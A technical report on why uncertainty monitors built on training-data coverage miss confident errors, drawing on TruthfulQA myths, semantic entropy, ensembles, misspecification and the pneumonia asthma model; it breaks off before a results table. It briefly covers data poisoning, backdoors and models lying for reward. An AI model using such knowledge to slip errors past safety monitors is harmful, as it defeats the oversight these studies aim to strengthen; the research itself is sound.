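# Confident errors in well-covered regions that coverage-based uncertainty misses

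## Confident errors and the signals meant to catch them

A confident error is a wrong answer that scores low on a model's uncertainty measures. Such errors matter in AI safety because many safeguards depend on detecting uncertainty. A monitor scores each input or answer, and when the score passes a threshold, the system declines to reply or refers the case to a person. Engineers usually build these monitors on the expectation that models make mistakes where their training data are sparse, which is often true. But a model can also learn something false about a subject on which it has plentiful training data, and a monitor that checks only for sparse data will miss the resulting errors.

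In a simple case from *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It answered that you may develop arthritis. The medical evidence does not support this. *Knuckle cracking and hand osteoarthritis* (2011), a study of 215 people aged 50 to 89 with hand X-rays, reported osteoarthritis in 18.1% of the knuckle-crackers and 21.5% of the rest, a gap that chance easily explains. A later evidence summary, *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), also found no association. The belief persists, and in Popular Science's *Will cracking my knuckles give me arthritis?*, Kevin deWeber, a physician who has studied the question, guesses that people who dislike the noise made up the story to stop it.

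The amount of training text about knuckle-cracking doesn't show whether the habit causes arthritis. A count of passages that mention knuckles and arthritis together would probably be high, partly because people repeat the warning and partly because doctors correct it. The count would be no lower if the warning were true.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the same point in set notation in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Let f be the model and Ω the function that gives the right answer to every input. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, and a perfect monitor would reject everything outside that set. An out-of-distribution detector is instead designed to reject everything outside D_ID, the set of inputs from the same distribution as the training data. D_f and D_ID need not match, so the detector can reject unfamiliar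 inputs that the model gets right and accept familiar inputs that it gets wrong.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Well covered by training data** | "Fado is the national music of Portugal" | "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis" |
| **Thinly covered** | A heavily over-brightened photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | The protein STARD10 regulates the mTOR pathway |

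The fado and STARD10 answers come from LLaMA 2 Chat, a language model by Meta, and are reported in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). When asked repeatedly about STARD10, the model connected it with the mTOR pathway, the cell's skeleton, meiosis and the breakdown of lipids; the reference answer is that the protein transfers lipids. The cat comes from Guérin and colleagues, whose image classifier still labelled it correctly at a brightness that cut accuracy on the test images to 38%. The table's rows reflect a judgement about how common each kind of input is, not a count of training examples. A monitor for thin coverage would stop the STARD10 answer and, needlessly, the cat, but would let both fado and knuckles through.

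### What the signals measure

In this report, a region of inputs is well covered if the training data contain many relevant examples, whether or not those examples are true. "Coverage" has other meanings in related work. In conformal prediction, where a model outputs a set of candidate answers, coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) uses this meaning when it reports "undercoverage" on hard or minority classes. In selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, coverage is the share of questions it answers.

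Density and distance scores measure coverage by training data directly. A density model estimates how probable an input is under the distribution of training inputs. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the usual score as −log P(x), which rises as inputs get rarer. Distance methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples, usually in the model's internal features rather than raw pixels or words. A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training features of each class and takes the distance to the nearest one, scaled by its spread. For text, researchers can also count how often relevant phrases occur in the training corpus. Even these signals depend on how inputs are represented. If the model's features do not separate two kinds of input, a distance score based on those features will treat them as close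 together.

Out-of-distribution scores are novelty signals, meant to detect inputs from outside the training distribution. Some are effectively distance scores. Others use the model's output, following *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which used a classifier's highest output probability to flag both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that neither kind measures novelty. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and output-based scores measure whether the model's output is split between its labels. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks may label a dog "truck" with high confidence because the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. Output-based scores therefore tend to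 track coverage, but not always. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a separate term, misclassification detection, for finding wrong predictions inside the training distribution, which is the task closest to the knuckle case.

To measure ensemble disagreement, researchers train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the models agree on the training examples because they all fit them, but diverge on inputs where the data leave several answers open. Disagreement is therefore also an indirect signal of coverage. Agreement is evidence that the data point to one answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

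The remaining signals apply mainly to language models, which write in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each token a probability given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, though researchers often average their logarithms instead so that long answers do not look uncertain just because they are long. Token probability is a flawed signal because it is split between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

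Semantic entropy removes that defect. Farquhar and colleagues draw several answers to the same question from one model, varying only the random seed, and use a language model to judge whether each answer implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into one group. The score is the entropy over groups,

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. In the simplest version p(c) is just the fraction of samples in the group. Suppose a model answers a question about the cancer drug Sotorasib ten times, naming the correct target seven times and a wrong one three times. Its semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. Ten answers with one meaning give zero, and they give zero whether that meaning is Portugal or arthritis.

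A user can get a model's stated confidence by asking for a percentage, or by showing it an answer and reading off the probability it assigns to the word "True", a method known as P(True). The wording of the request can change the score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers fixed, changed only the prompt, and found that between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8. Scores based on hedging words can also mislead. In one case in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), phrases such as "I think" lowered the score of a correct answer that the model gave consistently across samples.

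### Kinds of uncertainty, and how to grade a detector

The reason to expect any of these output-based signals to track coverage is the idea of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more or better information could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler. The readings differ a little each time, and taking another doesn't make the ruler less noisy. Mucsányi and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as having multiple possible answers and epistemic uncertainty as having multiple possible models.

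According to Valdenegro-Toro, epistemic uncertainty is low where training points are dense and should rise where they are sparse. This is a reasonable description of how well the data determine a model's answer, but using it to judge whether the answer is true requires a further assumption. Mucsányi and colleagues explicitly assume that the model can represent the process that generated the data. Enough data will single out the right model only if this holds. Even then, the right model is the one that matches the process behind the training data. For a language model, that process is people writing, and some of what they write is false.

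Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in practice, and authors divide them differently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats inconsistency within one model as aleatoric and disagreement between models as epistemic. Farquhar and colleagues do not make this distinction for semantic entropy.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A calibrated model is therefore expected to make some confident errors. About ten of every hundred answers given with 90% confidence should be wrong, and the confidence score can't be used to tell which ones.

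AUROC grades a ranking. It is the chance that a detector scores a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Take a detector that scores seven answers:

- wrong answers: 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1
- right answers: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05

Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives twelve pairs. The errors at 0.9 and 0.6 each outscore all four right answers, and the error at 0.1 outscores only one, so the detector ranks nine of the twelve pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75. But the error at 0.1 is a confident error, and the detector ranks only one of its four pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. An AUROC over mixed errors can look respectable while completely hiding this kind of failure.

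### Four sources of confident error

Common myths are the most familiar source of these errors. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely, and they built their benchmark to provoke such answers. They contrast these with arithmetic errors, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. The model had not learned multiplication well enough, and more thorough learning from the same kind of data should help. In the case of the knuckle answer, the model had already learned its text rather well. *AI Deception* (2023) attributes the problem to the training goal, because predicting how a text will continue is a different task from modelling the world accurately.

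In data poisoning, an attacker inserts training examples to make a model learn something false or harmful. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) cites attacks on medical language models and a study of propaganda as a route into pretraining data. The planted pages add coverage, so a phrase count that includes them rises just as it would for honest pages.

A model can make systematic reasoning mistakes even when its training data contain no false statements. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, on questions that depend on a word's special local meaning, without providing the definition. When the word was a common one with a new meaning, the model's errors were so consistent that disagreement across ten samples detected them barely better than chance. A natural reading is that the model fell back on the word's ordinary meaning. Whether a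 coverage signal treats such a question as well covered depends on whether it counts examples of the word, which are abundant in the training data, or examples of the local usage, which may be absent.

A model can also learn a misleading pattern from accurate records. In the 1990s a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger. The project's neural networks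 were its most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use because nobody could see what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to the records of 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again.

Every record behind the asthma rule may have been correct. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) attributes the error to what the model was built to predict. It predicted survival under usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know who needed that care. More records from the same hospitals would not have fixed this. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong" for its intended use, though statistically true in the data. That is an expert's impression, not a measured rate, but it suggests the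 asthma rule was not unusual.

### The errors that semantic entropy sets aside

Semantic entropy is among the best-known methods for catching false answers from language models, and Farquhar and colleagues were careful about its scope. They aimed it at what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They expressly set aside three other mechanisms: consistent errors that a model learns from bad data, such as common misconceptions; lies that a model tells in pursuit of a reward; and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. These may look the same to a user, they argue, but need separate treatment. (The vocabulary has not settled. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for a question on which no tested variant of the prompt yields a correct answer,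 which would take in many of the steady errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude.)

Across 30 combinations of task and model, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy achieved an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences and 0.698 for P(True). The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including the consistent ones that the method cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. For the same reason, the 0.790 average does not measure performance on consistent errors alone.

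Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations made up a principal part of the errors. Their evidence comes from one of their baselines, a small classifier that learned from labelled examples to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. Such a classifier can in principle catch consistent errors as well as arbitrary ones, yet its AUROC was only 0.687. The inference is plausible for the models they tested, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and answered without reference passages. But the evidence is indirect, because the classifier may simply have been a weak detector, and comparing AUROCs does not show how many of the wrong answers were consistent.

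## Why more data can make a false belief more certain

The consistent errors that Farquhar and colleagues set aside have a simple statistical explanation. Suppose a learner reads texts about knuckle-cracking and estimates θ, the share that assert the arthritis myth. Its uniform prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If k of the first n texts assert the myth, Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution for θ with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. This distribution has mean (k + 1)/(n + 2), and its standard deviation measures how unsure the learner still is about θ.

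| Texts read | Texts asserting the myth | Posterior mean of θ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.0095 |

With a hundred times as many texts, the learner can estimate the share that assert the knuckle myth about eleven times as precisely. Its estimate is correct, because roughly nine in ten texts do assert the myth. The error occurs when someone treats certainty about that share as certainty that the myth is true.

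Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this shrinkage for classifiers. They measure epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the next label, and show that it falls in proportion to 1/n. For the text-counting learner, their formula reduces to 1/(2n) for any value of θ, which is 0.0005 after 1,000 texts. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric and comes from the split between texts that assert the myth and texts that deny it. Its entropy is about 0.33 for a 90–10 split and zero when the texts all agree. A language model that copied the 90–10 split would give the false answer nine times in ten, and ten samples from it would all repeat the myth about 35% of the time.

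Suppose a second learner estimates whether the myth is true, not just how often people repeat it. It treats each text as an independent source that is right 80% of the time. Each text that asserts the myth multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each denial divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, nine texts against one give 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1. Nine hundred against a hundred give 4⁸⁰⁰ to 1, where 4⁸⁰⁰ is a number with 482 digits.

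A third learner assumes that people repeat the myth at the same rate whether or not it is true. Each text then leaves the odds unchanged, so they are still even after a thousand texts. The texts cannot show which learner has the better assumption. If the second learner raised its estimate of its witnesses' reliability to 90%, it would fit the thousand texts exactly as well as the third.

### When no version of the model is right

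With reliability fixed at 80%, the second learner's model allows only two possibilities, that 80% of texts assert the myth or that 20% do. The real figure is 90%, so the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of it matches the process that generated the data. The learner still approaches certainty that the myth is true as it sees more texts, because 80% is much closer to 90% than 20% is.

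Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, studied smooth models with finitely many parameters. Under their conditions, the posterior shrinks to the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the true distribution of the data. "Closest" means smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the data's probability under the true distribution and under the model. They credit Robert Berk's papers of 1966 and 1970 with showing that the posterior concentrates there. Their own theorem shows that the posterior approaches a narrowing bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that this curve generally has the wrong width.

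In their example, the model assumes measurements with variance 1 and an unknown mean, while the real measurements have variance σ². The model's 95% interval has a half-width of 1.96/√n, but a correct one would have a half-width of 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 3, the model's interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time, however large n gets. If σ is below 1, the interval is too wide, so misspecification can also make a model underconfident. In this example the curve still settles on the true mean, which the theorem does not guarantee in general.

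More flexible models do not necessarily avoid this problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* gives the corresponding concentration result for models with infinitely many parameters whose prior leaves out the true distribution. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a fork in the road, where the right prediction has two peaks, left and right. A model restricted to a single bell curve predicts the average of the two and steers between the lanes. More recorded drives would make its estimate of that average more precise. Kato and colleagues add that ensembles usually combine models of one class, so every member can have the same limitation.

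Fixing the model of the data would help in the car example but not in the myth example, because the first learner already modeled the texts correctly.

### Two worlds with identical training data

The difficulty can be put as an argument with three premises.

1. There are two possible worlds, A and B, with the same training data D, word for word. In A knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and in B it does not.
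2. The uncertainty score for a question x depends only on D, on x, and on choices fixed in advance, such as the architecture, the prior and the random seed. Call those choices c, so that the score is s = g(D, x, c).
3. A function that receives the same inputs returns the same output.

The model therefore gives the same answer with the same score in both worlds. If that answer is arthritis, it is right in A and wrong in B, so any threshold that flags the error in B also flags the correct answer in A. The result is much the same if the random seed varies, because the scores then have the same distribution in both worlds.

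Premise 3 is logic. Premise 2 describes density, distance, ensemble disagreement, token probability and semantic entropy when engineers compute them for a model without giving it outside information. Nothing in the argument depends on the size of the model. (A similar problem affects backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through training data, which nobody can tell from natural features without further assumptions.)

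Such scores can still be useful despite this argument. If most well-attested claims are true, a score that gives them high confidence will usually be right. But it cannot identify false claims whose training data look the same as a true claim's. How many false beliefs are like that depends on premise 1, which can fail in several ways.

Dissent could make the texts in the two worlds differ. Doctors in world B write corrections, which doctors in world A would have less reason to write, so a score sensitive to disagreement could detect the difference. But disagreement only shows that a question is disputed, not which side is wrong. People also dispute true claims, so a monitor that flagged every claim with 10% dissent would flag many true ones. It would also miss a falsehood that nobody had yet questioned.

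A false claim may also conflict with other things in the data. If knuckle cracking caused arthritis, the X-ray study described earlier would probably have found more arthritis among people who crack their knuckles, but it found slightly less. A model that connected the two could lower its confidence in the myth. This helps most when a claim has many recorded consequences, and some implausible beliefs that researchers implant in models are fragile. It helps least with isolated facts such as an obscure person's birthday, because a wrong date contradicts almost nothing else in the data.

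Learners can also weight sources by their reliability. Suppose forum posts on medicine are right 55% of the time and journal articles 99%. Nine independent posts asserting the myth multiply its odds by (0.55/0.45)⁹, or about 6, while one article denying it divides them by 99. Together, the evidence favors the denial by about 16 to 1. But the learner has to estimate these reliabilities. If it estimates them from how often sources agree with one another, a group of sources that copied the same mistake will look reliable. If it estimates them from subjects where it can check the answers, it must assume that a source's record in those subjects carries over to medicine.

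All three escapes rely on a difference between the training data of A and B. An outside observation works even when their data are identical, because it removes premise 2. If somebody X-rays hands, the score can depend on a result that was not in D. If engineers then add the X-rays to the training data, the argument applies again to the larger D, but only for questions that the X-rays leave open.

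### Noise, bias and variance

Ensembles are a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and the standard breakdown of prediction error shows what they leave out. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use a general form of it that covers many ways of scoring predictions. For squared error it reads

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²].

Here y is a new label, f is the true average label for input x, f̂ is the prediction of one trained model, and f̄ is the average prediction over many possible training sets and random seeds. The three terms on the right are noise, squared bias and variance. Each model in an ensemble gives its own f̂, and comparing them gives an estimate of at least part of the variance. The bias can't be estimated this way because that requires f, which is unknown.

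Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem on artificial data, where they know the true curve f. The curve oscillates sharply with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and is smooth with large noise on the right. They train an ensemble of small neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a noise level. Regularization, the pressure during training towards simpler functions, keeps the networks from following the oscillations. The networks all miss the curve in much the same way, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is low exactly where it is most wrong about the curve.

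The networks learn their noise estimate from the gaps between their predictions and the labels. Those gaps include the bias, so the bias inflates the estimate. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the learned variance will be near 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, which implies a noise standard deviation of about 0.51. The ensemble therefore counts an error that a better model could remove as irreducible noise.

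Findings differ on how well ensembles capture even the variance. Jiménez and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten networks with a reference built from 20 fresh datasets, with ten seeds for each. The ensemble captured the variation between seeds but missed the variation between datasets. Jain and Bates found in their tests that seeds account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, which they think is why ensembles work well. But their theory assumes a well-specified model, so it doesn't rule out errors from bias.

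### Labels that are consistently false

Underfitting, as in the oscillating curve, leaves a residual, a gap between predictions and labels. A monitor that measured total uncertainty, including noise, could flag an underfitted region, but not one with consistently false labels, because those leave no such gap.

For example, a model might learn to predict a bathroom scale's readings from people's height and build, when the scale always reads 2 kg too heavy. If height and build determined weight exactly, the model would predict every reading perfectly with enough data. Ensemble members would agree, the estimated noise would be zero, and the predictions would match new readings from the same scale. The bias in the formula above would also be zero, because f is the average *reading*. The 2 kg error is the difference between f and people's actual weight, and no term in the formula represents it.

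| Source of error | Ensemble disagreement | Estimated noise | Error on new labels from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Usually high | Varies | High |
| Underfitting | Can be low | High | High |
| Consistently false labels | Low | Low | Low |

The widely used dataset RVL-CDIP holds 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, each labelled as one of 16 types, such as letter, memo or invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that human reviewers checked the whole collection and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Yet the best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set's error rate is near the average for the collection, that model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. It may have memorized some of them, since 35.2% of the test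 pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

The reviewers used written criteria for each category, which the original release lacked. "Wrong" here therefore means contrary to these later criteria, and reasonable people may disagree about some of the 10.5%.

### Predicting the error directly

If disagreement between models misses bias, one alternative is to measure a model's errors and learn where they occur. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, do this with a second model:

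1. Train the main model as usual.
2. Run it on held-out examples, which it has not trained on, and record its error on each.
3. Train a second model to predict the size of that error from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the noise.

The resulting uncertainty estimate is u(x) = e(x) − a(x), where e is the predicted error and a is the noise estimate. For squared error, u estimates the squared distance between the model's prediction and the best possible one, which includes bias as well as variance. Researchers can sometimes measure the noise by repeating an experiment on the same input. Where they cannot, Lahlou and colleagues set a to zero and treat the predicted error as a cautious upper estimate.

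In the oscillating-curve example, the first model would make large errors on held-out points on the left, and the second model could learn to predict large errors there. Jiménez and colleagues therefore describe loss-predicting methods as robust to model bias, though these methods require training and maintaining another model.

DEUP can also work without a fixed held-out set when a system keeps gathering data. The system tests the current model on each new example before adding it to the training set. In this setting the input alone was not enough for good estimates, so Lahlou and colleagues also gave the error predictor features such as the local density of training data and the main model's variance. Density is a coverage signal, and the error predictor learns from observed mistakes how much weight to give it. If errors were just as common in dense regions as in sparse ones, the predictor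 could learn to ignore density.

Whether DEUP can detect these errors depends on its held-out labels. If they come from the same faulty scale, every recorded error will be zero, and the second model will learn to predict zero however many readings it gets. It will learn about the 2 kg error if some of the same people are also weighed on an accurate scale. For language models, somebody has to check a sample of answers against a source more reliable than the training text. The sample also has to resemble the questions that matter, because an error predictor trained on verified answers about geography may be no use for medical myths.

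### Correct records, wrong lesson

The pneumonia records that made asthma look protective show that even accurate labels may not be enough. The two-worlds argument fits this case closely. In one world asthma itself protects people with pneumonia, and in the other it endangers them but intensive care more than makes up for the danger. Either world could produce the same records, but the two differ in what happens to an asthmatic patient whom a doctor sends home.

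Data on more patients treated in the same way would not distinguish between those worlds, but a different kind of information might. Caruana and colleagues' dataset had 46 features per patient, and none recorded whether the patient went to intensive care. With that feature, researchers could at least have compared patients who received similar treatment, although doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment could still have biased the comparison.

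Held-out testing would not have caught the problem either. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 others from the same dataset. Those test patients had received the same kind of care, so the asthma pattern would tend to improve a model's test score, and an error predictor trained on their outcomes would have no basis for flagging it. Resampling the patients would also have missed the problem, because it does not change how hospitals treated them. The later, more readable model averaged 100 rounds of bagging, each trained on a random resample of the patients, and the variation between rounds gave the error bars on its graphs.

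People caught the asthma rule because they could read it and knew enough medicine to find it absurd. A simple logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and its builders could correct it by changing one weight. In the readable model, Caruana and colleagues could delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and wanted further investigation before editing those terms. The 1990s project had not recognized either pattern.

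Whether the asthma rule counts as an error depends on how the model is used. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An uncertainty score computed from the records would be the same for both uses.

### Facts that appear only once

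The best-known recent theory of language-model errors addresses the opposite case, too little data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern a model could learn. Their lower bound on the error rate depends on the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The bound extends an earlier result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to include prompts and "I don't know" answers.

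The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the items in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays will put some probability on statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen, and it can only guess the dates. Formally, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

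where sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays m is 364. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms come to about one percentage point together, so a well-calibrated model should err at least 19% of the time.

These errors tend to look uncertain. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement across samples is a good warning in such a case. Kalai and colleagues also note that large models seldom err on facts that texts mention often, such as Einstein's birthday.

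The theorem, however, assumes that the training data contains no errors. If p is the distribution of training text and E is the set of false statements, this means p(E) = 0. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would state falsehoods as often as the training text does, so it would state none only if this assumption held. In the knuckle example, it would assert the myth in nine answers out of ten, yet its miscalibration δ would be zero because the theory defines calibration relative to the text. Adding correct copies of a fact seen once would correct the error, but adding more text like the existing text about a myth would keep the false answer dominant.

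Kalai and colleagues discuss such errors under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out". They note that large training corpora often contain many factual errors, which base models (models before any further training) may reproduce. They consider the statistical point self-evident and do not treat it formally, adding only that realistic, error-ridden data should push error rates above their lower bounds. They also say that post-training, in which developers refine a base model, reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Much of post-training uses people's ratings of answers, which can add information missing from the original text. These ratings can correct a myth that raters recognize as false, though raters who believe it may reinforce it.

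## Tests of novelty, density and data-coverage detectors

Researchers can rarely compare a language model's errors with its training text, because most developers keep that text private. RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models from 2023, is an exception. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed the models' training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, apart from a small collection of books, to look up how often any phrase occurs. They tested whether these counts could separate right answers from wrong ones.

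Two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered questions from three datasets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general-knowledge questions that the model must answer from memory. CoQA supplies a passage, and the answer is usually a short phrase from it. For each phrase length from one to five tokens, Zhang and colleagues averaged the counts of all phrases of that length in the question. They did the same for one- and two-token phrases in the answer, and counted the whole answer and key phrases from the question. They marked an answer wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer, though a looser criterion gave similar trends.

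For the larger model, question counts had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two general-knowledge sets, so the model was right somewhat more often when the wording of the question was common in its training data. On CoQA, question counts had no measurable relation to correctness. The model's probability for its own answer predicted correctness better than the counts did on all three sets.

The counts may explain part of the weakness. One question in the study asks who wrote the Communist Manifesto, "published on Feb 21, 1848". The tokens that make up "Manifesto" occur together about 1.6 million times in the corpus and "21, 1848" about 4,600 times, so an average over phrases mostly reflects the most common one. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. About 44% of the five-token phrases in NQ-Open questions occur nowhere in the corpus, although it may well cover their subjects in other words. A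 better measure of coverage might therefore score above 0.6.

Answers with very high counts were often wrong. Among rarer answers, which tended to be real names, higher counts went with correct answers. The examples that Zhang and colleagues give of frequent wrong answers are formatting failures rather than widely repeated myths. Asked when the Tower of London was finished, the model printed only the label that introduces a question, which is very common in training text. Small models of that generation made such mistakes more readily than current models do, so the finding about frequent answers may not apply to them.

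Zhang and colleagues also trained small decision trees to predict errors, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Adding counts and the question's probability to the answer's probability raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA, from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA, and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open. Because both were added, the counts may not account for all of the improvement. The NQ-Open gain is also less impressive than it looks, because a plain threshold on the answer's probability already scored 64.2% there, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points over five runs, and a neural network given the same extra information improved by only about four points. Part of the tree's advantage came from isolating a group of those formatting failures.

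### What novelty detectors measure

Most detectors use the model's internal features or its output rather than the training text. Li and colleagues argue that neither kind measures novelty, and they tested both on images. In one experiment, they trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance barely separated the dogs from the familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.537. (Here AUROC compares new inputs with familiar ones, not errors with correct answers.) The classifier had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely.

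Li and colleagues found similar problems in larger models. They used the highest output probability as a novelty score for 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the score also accepted an average of 66.5% of images from three new datasets. They found the same problem in a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Output-based scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a new dataset of image captions and 83–88% from one built on Wikipedia questions.

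The scores also raise false alarms. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier may reasonably be uncertain between labels even on a familiar kind of picture. Output-based scores separated such photographs from new images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues estimated how much a better detector could achieve by training a classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and new images, which a real detector would not have. The classifier still could not fully separate the two by their features, and even for the largest model its error on the hardest set was above 5%. Ordinary distance scores did worse because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When the researchers used the new images to choose the most useful features, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average, but the features that worked best for one new dataset made detection worse on others.

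Estimating density directly does not avoid the problem. In a one-dimensional example from the same work, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and new data follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. The true density of the familiar data is equal at −2 and +2, so a detector based on it scores them as equally suspicious, even though the new data are mostly positive. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Scoring higher values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but that rule requires knowing where the new data will be.

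Li and colleagues also tested whether epistemic uncertainty helps detect novel inputs. They fitted a Bayesian final layer to features of airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that novelty detection got worse as they added training images. Uncertainty about the model's parameters shrank, as the theory predicts, although the number of possible new inputs did not. Performance approached that of a single model with no parameter uncertainty.

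### New inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often merge the task of detecting new inputs with that of detecting wrong answers on familiar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* called them "two related problems".

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two labels for testing detectors. A failure label records whether the classifier was wrong, and an outlier label records whether the input came from outside the training distribution. Many researchers say they aim to detect failures but grade their detectors on outliers. Under outlier grading, a detector gains credit for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier mislabels it. The outlier label can also be ambiguous. For example, a classifier might learn to tell apes from bears and then see a breed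 of ape absent from its training data. People may disagree about whether that image is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier answered "ape".

Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors from both traditions using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). A monitor accepts a growing share of the answers, most confident first, and AURC is the average error rate among the accepted answers across all shares. A lower AURC is better. The results below are AURC values multiplied by 1,000 for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. Softmax confidence is the classifier's highest output probability.

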